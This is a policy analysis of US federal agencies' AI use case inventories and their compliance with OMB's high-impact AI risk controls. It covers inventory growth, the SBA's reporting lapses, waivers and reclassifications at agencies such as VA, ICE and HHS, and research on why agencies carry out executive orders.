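Reported federal AI uses grew 69 percent from 2024 to 2025, the figure Brookings uses, when measured from the 2,133 uses at 41 agencies that OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) shows by January 23, 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 105 percent, measured from 1,757 uses. That base is close to the early count in the CIO Council's *AI in Action*, which found more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies. The 69 percent figure is the better comparison because the later 2024 total includes the agencies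 that filed late.

NASA accounted for much of the remaining growth, as its list went from 18 uses to 425. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA's use of AI had not changed much and that the agency was now including research uses it had previously left out. Energy's list grew from 79 to 340. Both agencies' numbers had fallen the year before, after the 2024 instructions clarified what counted as research and development, their officials told GAO.

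| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the early 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| From the later 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Later count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Later count, without NASA and Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |

The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest list and added 176 entries, but NASA added more than twice as many. Government Executive nevertheless attributes the growth to the department. The 40 percent in the last row is probably closer to the growth in actual use, though other agencies may also have reported more thoroughly than before.

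The total also includes systems that are not in operation. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside database built from OMB's file, lists 1,040 of the 3,611 uses as deployed, 1,479 as not yet deployed, 440 as pilots and 314 as retired. It lists no stage for the rest.

The 2025 list has entries from 41 agencies, according to both Brookings and the outside database. Government Executive refers to "56 submitting agencies" without explaining the number. The other 15 may have sent OMB only a notice that they used no AI, or only the short form for everyday software. Either would count as a submission without adding an entry to the list.

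The 2024 and 2025 lists each include 41 agencies, but not the same 41. Brookings found that nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, so at least nine from the 2024 list must have dropped out. One was probably the Agency for International Development, which had listed 137 uses before the administration closed it. Small agencies still report few uses. Eleven agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees filed a combined 60 entries, or 2 percent of the total.

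### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies and helps them win federal contracts, published no inventory for any year from 2021 through 2024. It published its first in March 2026. GAO investigated the missing inventories and found that the reasons varied by year.

In 2021 SBA began using a machine learning system to detect fraud in its pandemic loan programs. But through 2023 its officials believed they had nothing to report because they had asked about AI only in the chief information officer's office. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wrote in 2024 to ask why the agency had not reported AI uses it had publicly acknowledged.

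That year SBA introduced a central form for collecting AI uses from the whole agency, which produced an internal list of 21 uses at various stages of adoption. SBA said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December 2024, but it never did. Officials later couldn't tell GAO why, or whether SBA had sent the list to OMB. Nobody had written down the procedure or the decisions, and the employees responsible had left. OMB's combined list for 2024 has no entry for SBA.

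In March 2025 SBA paused all its AI uses while new leaders reviewed them. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the agency's chief information officer changed several times in this period. SBA released its 2025 inventory on March 12, 2026, about six weeks late. The inventory listed seven uses dated 2025, all in early development with no end users yet.

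The 21 older uses may never appear in public. OMB's instructions define a retired use as one that the agency listed the year before and has since discontinued. Read literally, the definition lets an agency that skipped a year leave out any use it discontinued in the meantime.

SBA was one of only three civilian CFO Act agencies to meet the 2021 standard for security logs on time, so general incompetence doesn't explain its failures. The inventory wasn't a large task either, with 21 entries to publish in 2024. In the first three years SBA didn't search widely enough, and in the fourth it had a list but no one was accountable for publishing it. Staff then left, and nobody could explain the lapse. In February 2026 SBA was still deciding who should handle the inventory.

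GAO recommended that SBA write down its reporting procedures and assign responsibility for them. SBA agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. The House has passed the *SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026*, which would require SBA to report on its use of AI. Another bill in the U.S. Congress (2026) would give SBA 45 days to submit a plan for carrying out GAO's recommendation. A new reporting duty alone would add little, because SBA already had one, but having to submit a plan would at least make the agency decide who is responsible.

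### What each part of the form fixes

A template with fixed fields lets readers find every blank, but somebody still has to make agencies fill them in. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information on risk controls. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI uses, while others did not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had given more detail in 2024 about how it protected veterans. The department may still be taking the same precautions, but its inventory no longer describes them.

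Identification numbers would let readers follow a system even if an agency renamed it, but OMB's instructions allow agencies to leave them out of the public version. Without them, readers can't tell whether a system that disappears from the list was shut down, merged with another or renamed. Researchers have the same problem finding out which uses agencies have reclassified as lower risk.

Outsiders can now check for an agency's inventory at one fixed web address, and if nothing is posted there, the agency is plainly late. In 2022 the Stanford researchers had to look for each inventory at a suggested address, through a general web search, on the agency's own site and in a White House library, and they still couldn't be sure they had found everything.

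Requiring a notice from agencies without AI removes the most common ambiguity of 2022, because an agency that publishes nothing has now clearly failed to comply. It also gives auditors a statement they can test, as Lawrence and colleagues did with the Department of Housing and Urban Development's notice. But the notice is only as reliable as the search behind it, and SBA's officials sincerely believed they had nothing to report. OMB could ask agencies to list the offices they consulted. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* (2025) partly does this by reporting that all 42 of the department's components responded.

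None of these measures can reveal a system that an agency has left out, so someone outside the agency has to look for it. OMB reviews submissions against the required fields, which can catch a blank field but not an omitted system. GAO looks further, but its SBA audit took from September 2024 to May 2026 and covered only that agency's reporting. Under the DATA Act, inspectors general tested samples of spending data at every large agency in repeated rounds. OMB's inventory instructions include no similar check.

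Such a check could start from other records that agencies already produce about their software, including privacy assessments, security authorizations and contracts, rather than from the agency's own list. An auditor could take a sample of these records, pick out the systems that use AI and see whether the inventory includes them. The Stanford researchers found the omission at Customs and Border Protection in much this way, from documents the agency itself had published.

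### Why leaving things out pays

An agency that lists a system must complete the form, update the entry every year and answer questions from reporters and Congress. If it marks the system as high-impact, it must also document risk controls. It can avoid all this work by leaving the system off the list, unless someone finds out.

Audits can strengthen this incentive if they examine only what agencies submit. In 2023, GAO recommended corrections only to agencies that had filed an inventory. SBA received no such recommendation, although it had a fraud detection system to report and had filed no inventory. A public grade like those on the FITARA scorecard would have the same flaw if it measured the quality of entries without checking for missing ones.

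Agencies sometimes have reasons to report more AI uses. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's long list may have helped it show why it needed AI funding, which it later received. An administration that promotes AI may also welcome a high total. These incentives encourage agencies to report uses that make them look capable, such as weather forecasting, much more than systems that help decide whom to investigate or whose benefits to stop. The inventories can therefore grow every year and still omit some of the systems the public has most reason to know about.

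One alternative is to require disclosure before an agency can use a system. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) points to Canada, which in 2025 launched a registry similar to the American inventory. A separate Canadian directive requires a public risk score and impact assessment for automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens. Officials must explain the risks and benefits and consult certain stakeholders from the time they conceive the project. Offices have a reason to complete the assessment because it is part of getting a system approved. Canadian agencies could still misclassify a system to avoid the process. The article argues that Canada should also invite public comments and require agencies to respond before they deploy sensitive systems.

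## Risk controls on high-impact government AI

Under M-25-21, an agency may use high-impact AI only if it first tests the system and assesses its effects, then keeps monitoring it. These controls require staff to examine the AI itself and switch it off if it doesn't meet the requirements, which publishing a plan or appointing an official does not. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that the controls were in place.

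### Which systems the controls cover

Under Vought's definition, AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a significant decision, so the same product can be high-impact in one office but not in another. The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition in law enforcement and decisions about benefits. A use can be high-impact even if an employee reviews every output.

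To overturn the presumption, an agency official has to explain in writing why a particular use doesn't meet the definition and notify the chief AI officer, who can disagree.

Agencies marked 445 AI uses as high-impact in their 2025 inventories, or 12.3 percent of the total, according to Brookings. Nearly half of these, 215, were at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), Military Times reported. They include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. FedScoop found that a high-impact tool at the Justice Department predicts whether prisoners will reoffend.

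### The seven controls

VA's Ambient AI Scribe listens to medical appointments and drafts notes for the patient's record. VA is still piloting it but already applies all seven controls, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The examples below illustrate what each control could involve for such a tool, not how VA tested its own.

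The first control requires staff, before using the AI, to test it against the results they expect in practice and plan how to reduce the risks. For an AI scribe, clinicians could compare draft notes with recordings of appointments and count the errors. If the company won't share its model, the agency can submit test cases and study the outputs, or give the company test data and ask for the results.

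Testers also have to judge how serious each error is. The inspector general cites a study of AI-generated clinical documentation with a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent, meaning false content presented as fact. The AI also left out 3.5 percent of sentences with relevant clinical information. The researchers rated 44 percent of the hallucinations and 17 percent of the omissions as major. A major hallucination could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

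Next comes the impact assessment, a document with seven parts:

- the AI's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and whether it suits the task
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- a schedule for reassessing the system
- costs and expected savings
- comments from a reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system
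- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

The third control, monitoring, begins once the system is in use. Staff have to look for declining performance, security problems and changes in how people use the AI. An AI scribe that works well in routine checkups might do worse after a software update or in a clinic that uses different vocabulary.

Fourth, the people who operate the system need regular training specific to it. A doctor using an AI scribe should know, for example, that a symptom left out of the notes is harder to notice than one recorded incorrectly.

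Fifth, the agency has to decide where a person must be able to step in and, when practicable, include a fail-safe that limits serious harm. For a scribe, this could mean that a note stays a draft until the clinician approves it.

The sixth control requires agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Agencies can use an existing appeals process.

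Finally, users and the public need a way to give feedback, which the agency must use in its decisions about the AI.

Several of these duties have qualifiers such as "when practicable" and "where appropriate," so two agencies can both claim to comply while doing very different amounts of work. The guidance also gives little direction on privacy, which every impact assessment must cover. In March 2026 GAO compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that an expert panel had identified in agencies' use of AI. The guidance addressed two of them: improving employees' skills and expanding the use of AI systems with privacy protections.

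It didn't fully address the other eight, including how to audit a model that contains sensitive information and how to measure effects on privacy. GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks and either issue more guidance or help agencies share what they have learned. OMB did not comment on the draft, and both recommendations are open. Staff assessing a tool that listens to medical appointments therefore have to work out much of the privacy review themselves.

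### What the public can see

OMB's inventory form adds nine fields for deployed high-impact uses. Seven are multiple choice, one requires a written description of the AI's potential impacts, and one is a checklist of steps taken to get feedback. An agency therefore has to report whether it tested a system, but not the results.

GAO officials described their standard to Military Times as "Show me, don't just tell me." Some entries include results even though the reporting form didn't require them. VA reported 98.12 percent accuracy for a tool that fills in answers on memoranda about veterans' exposure to toxic substances. Staff had used it on more than 181,000 forms, which VA estimates saved 54,581 hours, or about 18 minutes per form. If the accuracy rate is per form, around 3,400 forms contained a mistake that someone had to catch.

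### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

A chief AI officer can waive one or more of the controls for a specific system. The officer must first assess the risks and conclude in writing that the control would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must renew it every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Agencies also had to publish a summary of each active waiver by April 3, 2026.

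Pilots are exempt if they are limited in size and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. Agencies must still apply the controls to pilots where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out.

If a high-impact system doesn't meet the controls and has no waiver or exemption, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. The agency itself classifies the system, chooses the reviewer and accepts the risk. OMB can ask for the documentation, but M-25-21 sets no penalty for leaving a noncompliant system running.

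An agency with unfinished controls can complete them, switch the system off, waive the missing controls, move the system back to a pilot, or reclassify it as not high-impact. Agencies seem to choose waivers least often. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found that 17 of 20 compliance plans described a waiver process, but no agency said it had approved a waiver.

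In April 2026 FedScoop found one waiver in use, at the Energy Department. It waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool didn't need a waiver, because Energy had classified it as not high-impact. The scarcity of waivers doesn't show that agencies finished the controls, because they can also avoid them by reclassifying a system, which takes less work and attracts less attention than a waiver.

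### Before the deadline

Brookings found gaps in more than 85 percent of the entries for deployed high-impact uses, but not all of these gaps mean noncompliance. Most agencies prepared their 2025 inventories before April 3, and OMB had told them to update the entries after that date. An agency may also have done the work but left the field blank.

In some cases, though, agencies themselves reported that the work was unfinished. None of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. Other parts of the Justice Department said their controls were also still in progress.

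In May 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, and Customs and Border Protection started using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by their faces and fingerprints. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported in January that ICE had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring plans, and had no adequate fail-safe or way for people to appeal a result. M-25-21 gave ICE until April to finish these controls. After that, it had to stop using the app unless it obtained a waiver or could justify an exemption.

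### April 3, 2026

FedScoop then asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table summarizes the main results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Reported one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
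| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Met some requirements for two high-impact uses, with no information on appeals; retired a third, which had been a pilot |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
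| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not ended any use for noncompliance; its inventory gave no risk levels |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

VA has the strongest record on risk controls because it had by far the most to do. Its April inventory had new sections for them, so its earlier blanks may account for much of the 85 percent that Brookings found government-wide. If so, VA's update alone would have lowered that figure considerably.

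NASA's entry shows that an agency can fill in the field for a control without having completed the control. VA told Military Times that it continuously monitors deployed high-impact systems and discontinues any that it can't bring into compliance. Its inventory doesn't include the reasons it retired individual systems, so readers can't tell which ones, if any, VA stopped using because of the controls. Labor's statement more directly suggests that the directive led an agency to switch off systems, but the department didn't identify them.

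### The five departments without an update

Of the five, only Homeland Security is known to have published an update since. The update came out in July 2026, more than three months late, and filled in most of the missing information. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several other changes.

ICE changed the status of a license plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to pilot and deleted its entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress." It gave no reason. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool that officers use in immigration interviews had been in operation since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

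ICE retired two of its high-impact systems. One, Hurricane Score, had been used since 2019 to rate how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. The other screened résumés and had been in use for about six months. These retirements are the clearest sign of a change in practice in the update, but it isn't known whether the controls prompted them. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at Brookings, guessed that Hurricane Score hadn't helped in the way ICE intended.

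Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, asked what had happened between April and July to the systems with no information on their controls. Homeland Security didn't respond to FedScoop before publication. If the controls were unfinished on April 3, any deployed system without a waiver should have been off during those months.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) may have had nothing to add. HHS said in its plan that all its divisions would apply the controls by April 3, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes legal commentary. But it had marked only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact and listed both as not yet deployed, so OMB's nine fields didn't apply. In June 2026 HHS was still listing its fiscal 2025 inventory, and it is unclear whether the department had revised it.

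One of the two HHS entries is puzzling. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands out* reports that, according to the entry, a contractor had already begun using the tool in 2024.

Commerce left the high-impact category out of its inventory, so outsiders couldn't tell which of its systems needed controls. Transportation's 2025 compliance plan described one of the more thorough procedures, with a special review committee and a database for tracking high-impact decisions, waivers and plans to reduce risk. The procedure may have helped its staff, but the public had no updated inventory to judge by. No later updates from Justice, Commerce or Transportation have been found.

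### Shutdowns and two years' notice

The federal government shut down in late 2025, and Homeland Security was more than 50 days into another, partial shutdown when FedScoop contacted agencies the following April. Shutdowns reduce the staff time available for testing and paperwork, so some delay was understandable.

Darrell West of Brookings rejected the excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries pointed out that agencies had been working on similar controls since March 2024. Young had required them to put testing, impact assessments, independent reviews, monitoring and training in place by December 1, 2024, or stop using the AI. Agencies could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year for a particular use.

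April 2026 was therefore the second deadline for much of the same work. The FBI, for example, had still not finished its impact assessments 13 months after the first deadline. It may have had extensions or waivers, and some of its systems may have been new.

The second version was also shorter. Young had required agencies to test some systems for differences in performance between demographic groups, notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and, where practicable, let them choose a human alternative. Vought dropped these as separate requirements. An agency that had met the 2024 standard would have had little more to do to comply in 2026.

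Compliance plans were due on September 30, 2025, but FedScoop found neither a plan nor an AI strategy for nine of the CFO Act agencies. NASA and Justice had already cited the shutdown, which began the day after the plans were due.

### From "significantly influence" to "principal basis"

The texts of the two memoranda show a smaller change in risk categories in 2025 than Brookings describes. Brookings describes a move from AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome to AI that was the principal basis for one, but "principal basis" was already part of Young's definitions. According to the Security Industry Association's *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024), OMB had added the phrase to its final memorandum, which narrowed the coverage from the draft.

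Young used the broader wording in the lists of uses that agencies had to presume were risky. If AI significantly influenced a bail decision, for example, the agency had to treat it as covered unless the chief AI officer personally determined otherwise after a documented risk assessment. Vought's presumption applies only to AI that is already a principal basis for a decision, and he allows another official to document the case for an exemption. An agency can therefore decide earlier and with less effort that a system is not covered.

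Vought's list of presumed uses also leaves out emotion detection, student monitoring and recommendations about child custody, all of which were on Young's lists. Agencies must still apply the general definition to these uses.

To see what happened in practice, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name.

| Change between 2024 and 2025 | Matched uses |
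|---|---|
| Kept a high-risk label | 175 |
| Lost it | 32 |
| Gained it | 8 |

Of the 207 uses in this group with a high-risk label in 2024, about 85 percent kept one. Agencies downgraded 32 uses and upgraded eight, which brought the number of labeled uses in the group to 183. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Nine of the downgrades were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that helps FBI field offices sort threats. Some of the upgrades involved health care billing and diagnosis.

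The comparison leaves out any system that an agency renamed, so the true numbers of downgrades and upgrades are probably higher. The share of high-risk uses across the whole inventory fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent, partly because NASA listed many research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14 percent.

### Correction or avoidance

Some downgrades were probably corrections. The Energy Department's two reclassified uses were Copilot Studio and Microsoft 365 Copilot, general office tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Unless staff used them to make significant decisions, the high-impact label was a mistake, and removing it freed people to check riskier systems. Agencies also raised the ratings of some systems, which they would have little reason to do if they only wanted to avoid work. In July, Homeland Security raised the rating of an airport screening tool and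 published information about its safeguards, though it said an appeals process was not applicable.

Other cases look more like avoidance. Customs and Border Protection had reported the safeguards for an app that travelers use to verify their identity. In July it downgraded the app without giving a reason and erased that information, so the public can no longer see the safeguards, even if they still exist.

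In 2025, agencies listed 110 AI uses that were presumed high-impact but that the agencies determined were not, according to FedScoop. Homeland Security's January inventory had 46 of these, almost as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department argued that ELITE's output was only address data in a standard format and was not a principal basis for any decision.

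That may be accurate, but officers can rely on an address to decide which door to knock on. Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that whether AI is a principal basis for a decision can be very hard to tell, because it usually informs a person who then decides. She thought asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process would be much easier. Her test would be clearer, but it would cover many more systems, and agencies were already struggling with the ones they had.

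Four AI uses at HHS had a high-risk label in 2024, and none of them had it in 2025. One of the four sorted reports about the safety of children released from the department's care and recommended which to handle first. A very similar entry in 2025, under a new name, covers extracting data from the reports and checking whether they are complete, but doesn't mention prioritizing them.

The lower rating makes sense if HHS removed the ranking function, because a tool that finds missing fields has less influence than one that decides which child's case staff read first. But if HHS changed only the description, it avoided the controls on a system where they matter a great deal. HHS didn't answer FedScoop's questions, and Anex-Ries noted that the published justifications were only two sentences long.

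A useful justification would describe what the AI produces, what else employees consider before deciding, and how often they reject the AI's output. If they almost never reject it, the AI is probably a principal basis for the decision, however the agency labels it. Agencies could measure the rejection rate during the monitoring that M-25-21 already requires for high-impact systems, but they would have to do so before downgrading the system.

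### The same task under two labels

An agency can also leave a risky use out of the high-impact category from the start. VA gives its staff two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. It didn't classify either as high-impact.

The VA Office of Inspector General looked at 135 prompts that employees had shared with colleagues through an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing information. Most of the clinical prompts thus used chatbots for much the same task as Ambient AI Scribe, but without the scribe's controls. VA doesn't know how many clinicians use the chatbots this way.

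VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to a search engine and said users were responsible for checking the results. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes new text, while a search engine finds existing pages. One leader said the guidance was to minimize bureaucratic oversight and push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level. This is a fair reading of part of M-25-21, which directs agencies to remove unnecessary requirements, but the memorandum also requires controls in proportion to the risk.

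VA had little chance of noticing harm from its chatbots. The inspector general searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. But the system had no category for AI, and VA couldn't identify which medical records a chatbot had helped write, so the lack of reports was not evidence that the chatbots were safe.

After an early warning from the inspector general in January 2026, VA brought its patient safety office into its AI reviews and began work on adding AI to the reporting system. It also agreed to write rules for using chatbots in clinical care and to consider whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to them. The target date is April 2027, a year after the deadline for high-impact AI.

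## How far staff, money and reporting explain compliance

Agencies named AI officials and published plans far more reliably than they finished the risk controls, which take much more work. The simplest explanation is that agencies carry out a directive when they have the staff, skills and money to do it. If so, large agencies should comply more often than small ones, agencies should finish less demanding tasks first, and compliance should fall after an agency loses staff.

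Capacity can also include leadership time, but including it makes the explanation almost impossible to refute, because one can blame any neglected task on busy leaders. A fair test therefore has to rely mainly on staff and money.

### Large agencies and small ones

In 2022, large agencies seemed much more likely than small ones to have an AI inventory. Lawrence and colleagues found inventories at 16 of the 37 departments and independent agencies with more than 400 employees. Subtracting those 37 from their full list leaves 41 smaller agencies, only one of which had an inventory. But many small agencies may have had no AI, and nobody had told them whether to publish a notice saying so.

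The 2024 compliance plans allow a fairer comparison because agencies that used no AI had to say so publicly. The table uses figures from Wang and colleagues and counts each department and its bureaus as one agency.

| Agencies | Published a plan or statement by October 20, 2024 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFO Act agencies | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| Other agencies with at least 1,000 employees | 6 | 11 | 55% |
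| All remaining agencies | 25 | 51 | 49% |

CFO Act agencies complied at a much higher rate than other agencies, but the rate doesn't rise steadily with size. Independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees did about as well as smaller ones, though some of the smaller ones may only have had to write a short statement that they used no AI. The CFO Act gave OMB more authority over the agencies it names, so closer supervision may explain their higher rate just as well as size does.

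Some large departments did worse than much smaller agencies. Justice, Commerce, Education, the Social Security Administration and the Small Business Administration (SBA) published their 2024 plans a few weeks late, while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the National Labor Relations Board and the Securities and Exchange Commission were on time. Justice and Commerce were late despite their expertise. Justice had a computer science professor as its chief AI officer, and Commerce includes the institute that develops federal AI standards.

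In other cases, too, compliance didn't match an agency's size or budget. By late 2022 the Environmental Protection Agency and the Agency for International Development had published plans on regulating AI, but the Transportation Department, which regulates the safety of aircraft and cars, had not. The Defense Department, which later requested $435 million for its AI office, had fully implemented none of GAO's ten earlier AI recommendations by late 2023. SBA met the 2021 standard for security logs on time, when most larger agencies failed, but didn't publish an AI inventory until 2026. Its size can't explain this, because the inventory was the easier task.

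An agency's size is also a poor measure of its capacity for a particular task, because a large department usually has more systems to list, test and secure. In April 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs documented controls for 90 deployed high-impact uses, while NASA had one to document. The number of qualified staff per system would be more informative, but the inventories don't include it.

### Cheap tasks and costly ones

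Agencies usually finished the tasks requiring few resources first. All 24 CFO Act agencies had named a chief AI officer by October 2024, but more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories still lacked some information on risk controls. The 2024 compliance plans show a similar pattern within a single task, OMB's instruction to share AI code, models and data. Of the 42 plans that Wang and colleagues read, 17 addressed sharing code, ten described ways to encourage it, and seven described ways to encourage sharing models and data.

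The timetable accounts for part of this pattern. OMB's 2024 memorandum gave agencies 60 days to name an officer, 180 days to publish a plan and about eight months to put the risk controls in place. The tasks that needed the fewest resources were due first, so agencies that were just working to the deadlines would also have done them first.

The tasks differ in how they affect the use of AI, as well as in cost. Appointing an officer doesn't stop anyone from using an AI system, but an unfinished risk control can. Officials who disliked oversight and officials who lacked staff would therefore complete the same tasks first.

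Some inexpensive tasks went undone for years, probably not for lack of money. The White House science office never sent agencies a list of who had to write an Agency AI Plan. SBA had an internal list of 21 AI uses in 2024 but didn't publish it.

### After the 2025 staff cuts

The third prediction is the hardest to check. All 24 CFO Act agencies published a compliance plan within four weeks of the 2024 deadline. After the 2025 deadline, FedScoop found neither a plan nor an AI strategy for nine of them. The capacity explanation predicts this drop, since the federal workforce shrank by about 250,000 people between the two deadlines. But the drop could also be due to the government shutdown, which began the day after the plans were due, or to the change of administration, which replaced the officials who cared about the first round.

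Agencies' AI inventories, however, grew by 69 percent from 2024 to 2025, though partly because agencies included research they had previously left out. Progress on GAO's AI recommendations had apparently stalled by the summer of 2024, before the cuts.

No published study appears to have compared each agency's staff losses with the change in its compliance. The detailed data from Wang and colleagues end in October 2024, three months before the change of president. The claim that the cuts reduced compliance with AI directives is therefore plausible but unproven.

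### Political will

Another explanation for poor compliance is that leaders didn't care enough about the tasks. The best evidence comes from OMB, which was more than two years late with the guidance it owed under the AI in Government Act, but issued it within five months of Biden's October 2023 order. OMB may have added some staff, but the main change was that the president wanted the guidance.

Public attention also seems to affect compliance. After Stanford researchers publicized the gaps in December 2022, agencies including Treasury, Interior, Transportation and the General Services Administration posted an inventory or an explanation within a few months. Some may already have been working on one, but they are unlikely to have hired many new people in that time.

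Lawrence and colleagues suggest that agencies neglect directives they don't expect to last, and their data allow a rough check. Agencies had verifiably implemented nine of the 23 requirements in the February 2019 order (39 percent), compared with three of the 22 in the order and the statute that followed Trump's election defeat (14 percent). But by November 2022 agencies had been able to work on the 2019 order for nearly four years and on the others for only about two.

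Lawrence and colleagues also describe other reasons an agency might neglect a duty it could perform. An agency answers to the president, Congress and the courts, so it may skip obligations that none of them enforces. Its staff may also see AI reporting as remote from their real work. The researchers still favor lack of capacity as the main explanation, citing research on front-line officials that attributes more failures to it than to ideological opposition.

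Political will and capacity are hard to separate because a leader who wants something done can assign people to it. The small AI staffs of 2024 partly resulted from earlier funding decisions. A statistical comparison of agencies with equal staffing would miss the effect that political will has on compliance through staffing.

### Orders for show

In *False Front*, Lowande argues that presidents issue orders they know will fail, because signing them pleases supporters and attracts attention. He draws on interviews, news coverage, presidential archives and thousands of executive actions.

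In the interview *Will Trump have unilateral power or just pretend he does?* (Grossmann 2024), Lowande estimated from the text of domestic orders that about one in four is largely empty. An empty order typically has a long rhetorical introduction, cites no statute and calls for advice or information, while a substantive one directly changes what the government does. The text can't show whether agencies obeyed, and Lowande said he couldn't tell policymakers what share of executive actions agencies carry out.

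By this standard the AI directives were mostly not empty, since they required inventories, plans and appointments. Lowande's argument better fits their vaguer duties, such as the 15 of 45 requirements in the 2022 count that had neither a deadline nor a definite product. His argument also helps explain why money rarely came with the orders, because the president gets the credit at the signing and agencies bear the cost later. The Biden White House did follow up on its AI order, though announcing completed tasks is another way to claim credit.

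An order issued for show can also use up an agency's capacity. After the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting, Barack Obama ordered federal law enforcement officers to request a trace whenever they recovered a gun. Previously, the investigating officer decided whether to request one. A single facility in West Virginia handles the traces, and its staff search paper and microfilm because the law forbids a database of gun owners. According to Lowande, a trace took five to seven days before the order and more than two weeks after it.

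Rudalevige (2026), in *Swept Away*, counts 217 orders in the first ten months of Trump's second term, compared with an average of 46 a year over the previous five decades. Some were little more than press releases, including one about weak showers. But Lowande pointed out in a talk described by the Center for Political Studies (2025) that many orders at once can strain the officials who have to carry them out. Staff levels alone therefore understate the pressure on an agency that is losing people and receiving more orders.

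### Orders that agencies help to write

Rudalevige (2021) finds in *By Executive Order* that agencies propose most executive orders and negotiate over their wording. This challenges the idea that the president decides and agencies then obey or resist.

Rudalevige studied a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 executive orders issued from 1937 to 2004. Notice & Comment's *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration* summarizes the results. Agencies did most of the drafting for about six in ten orders. Half of the orders took 33 days or less to prepare, but one took 1,646. He also found 237 proposed orders in OMB's archives that no president issued. The most common reason was objections from within the bureaucracy, at 37 percent.

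Compliance is harder to interpret because agencies can block some orders they couldn't or wouldn't carry out, so the ones that reach the Federal Register are probably easier to carry out than the average proposed order. Mayer describes this general problem as selection bias in *The Importance of Studying Things That Don't Happen*. A compliance rate calculated from issued orders may overstate how likely agencies are to carry out a demanding new task that a president imposes without consulting anyone.

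Negotiation also affects an order's wording. Another post on Notice & Comment says that the same political and administrative factors shape both the language of an order and how agencies implement it. Suppose an agency with few AI specialists persuades the White House to replace "shall test" with "shall consider testing", and then does nothing. The lack of specialists would have caused both the vague wording and the failure, but the wording would look like the cause of the failure.

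### When agencies respond to executive orders

The most direct statistical research on the subject covers executive orders in general. Kennedy (2014), in *Executive orders are not always effective*, counted an agency as having responded if it published a final rule that cited the order as part of its authority. His data run from 1989 to 2011, and the underlying article, *“Do This! Do That!” and Nothing Will Happen*, covers ten agencies.

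Any one order had just under a 2.5 percent chance of getting a response. The chance rose to about 8.5 percent if the order named the agency, about 35 percent if it called for a formal rule, and more than 67 percent if it did both. The useful result is the increase when an order specifies who must do what. The lowest figure is not a compliance rate, because many orders don't require a rule.

Kennedy also tested several features of the agencies:

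- Agencies with many separate parts responded about as often as simpler ones.
- The general political leaning of an agency made no noticeable difference.
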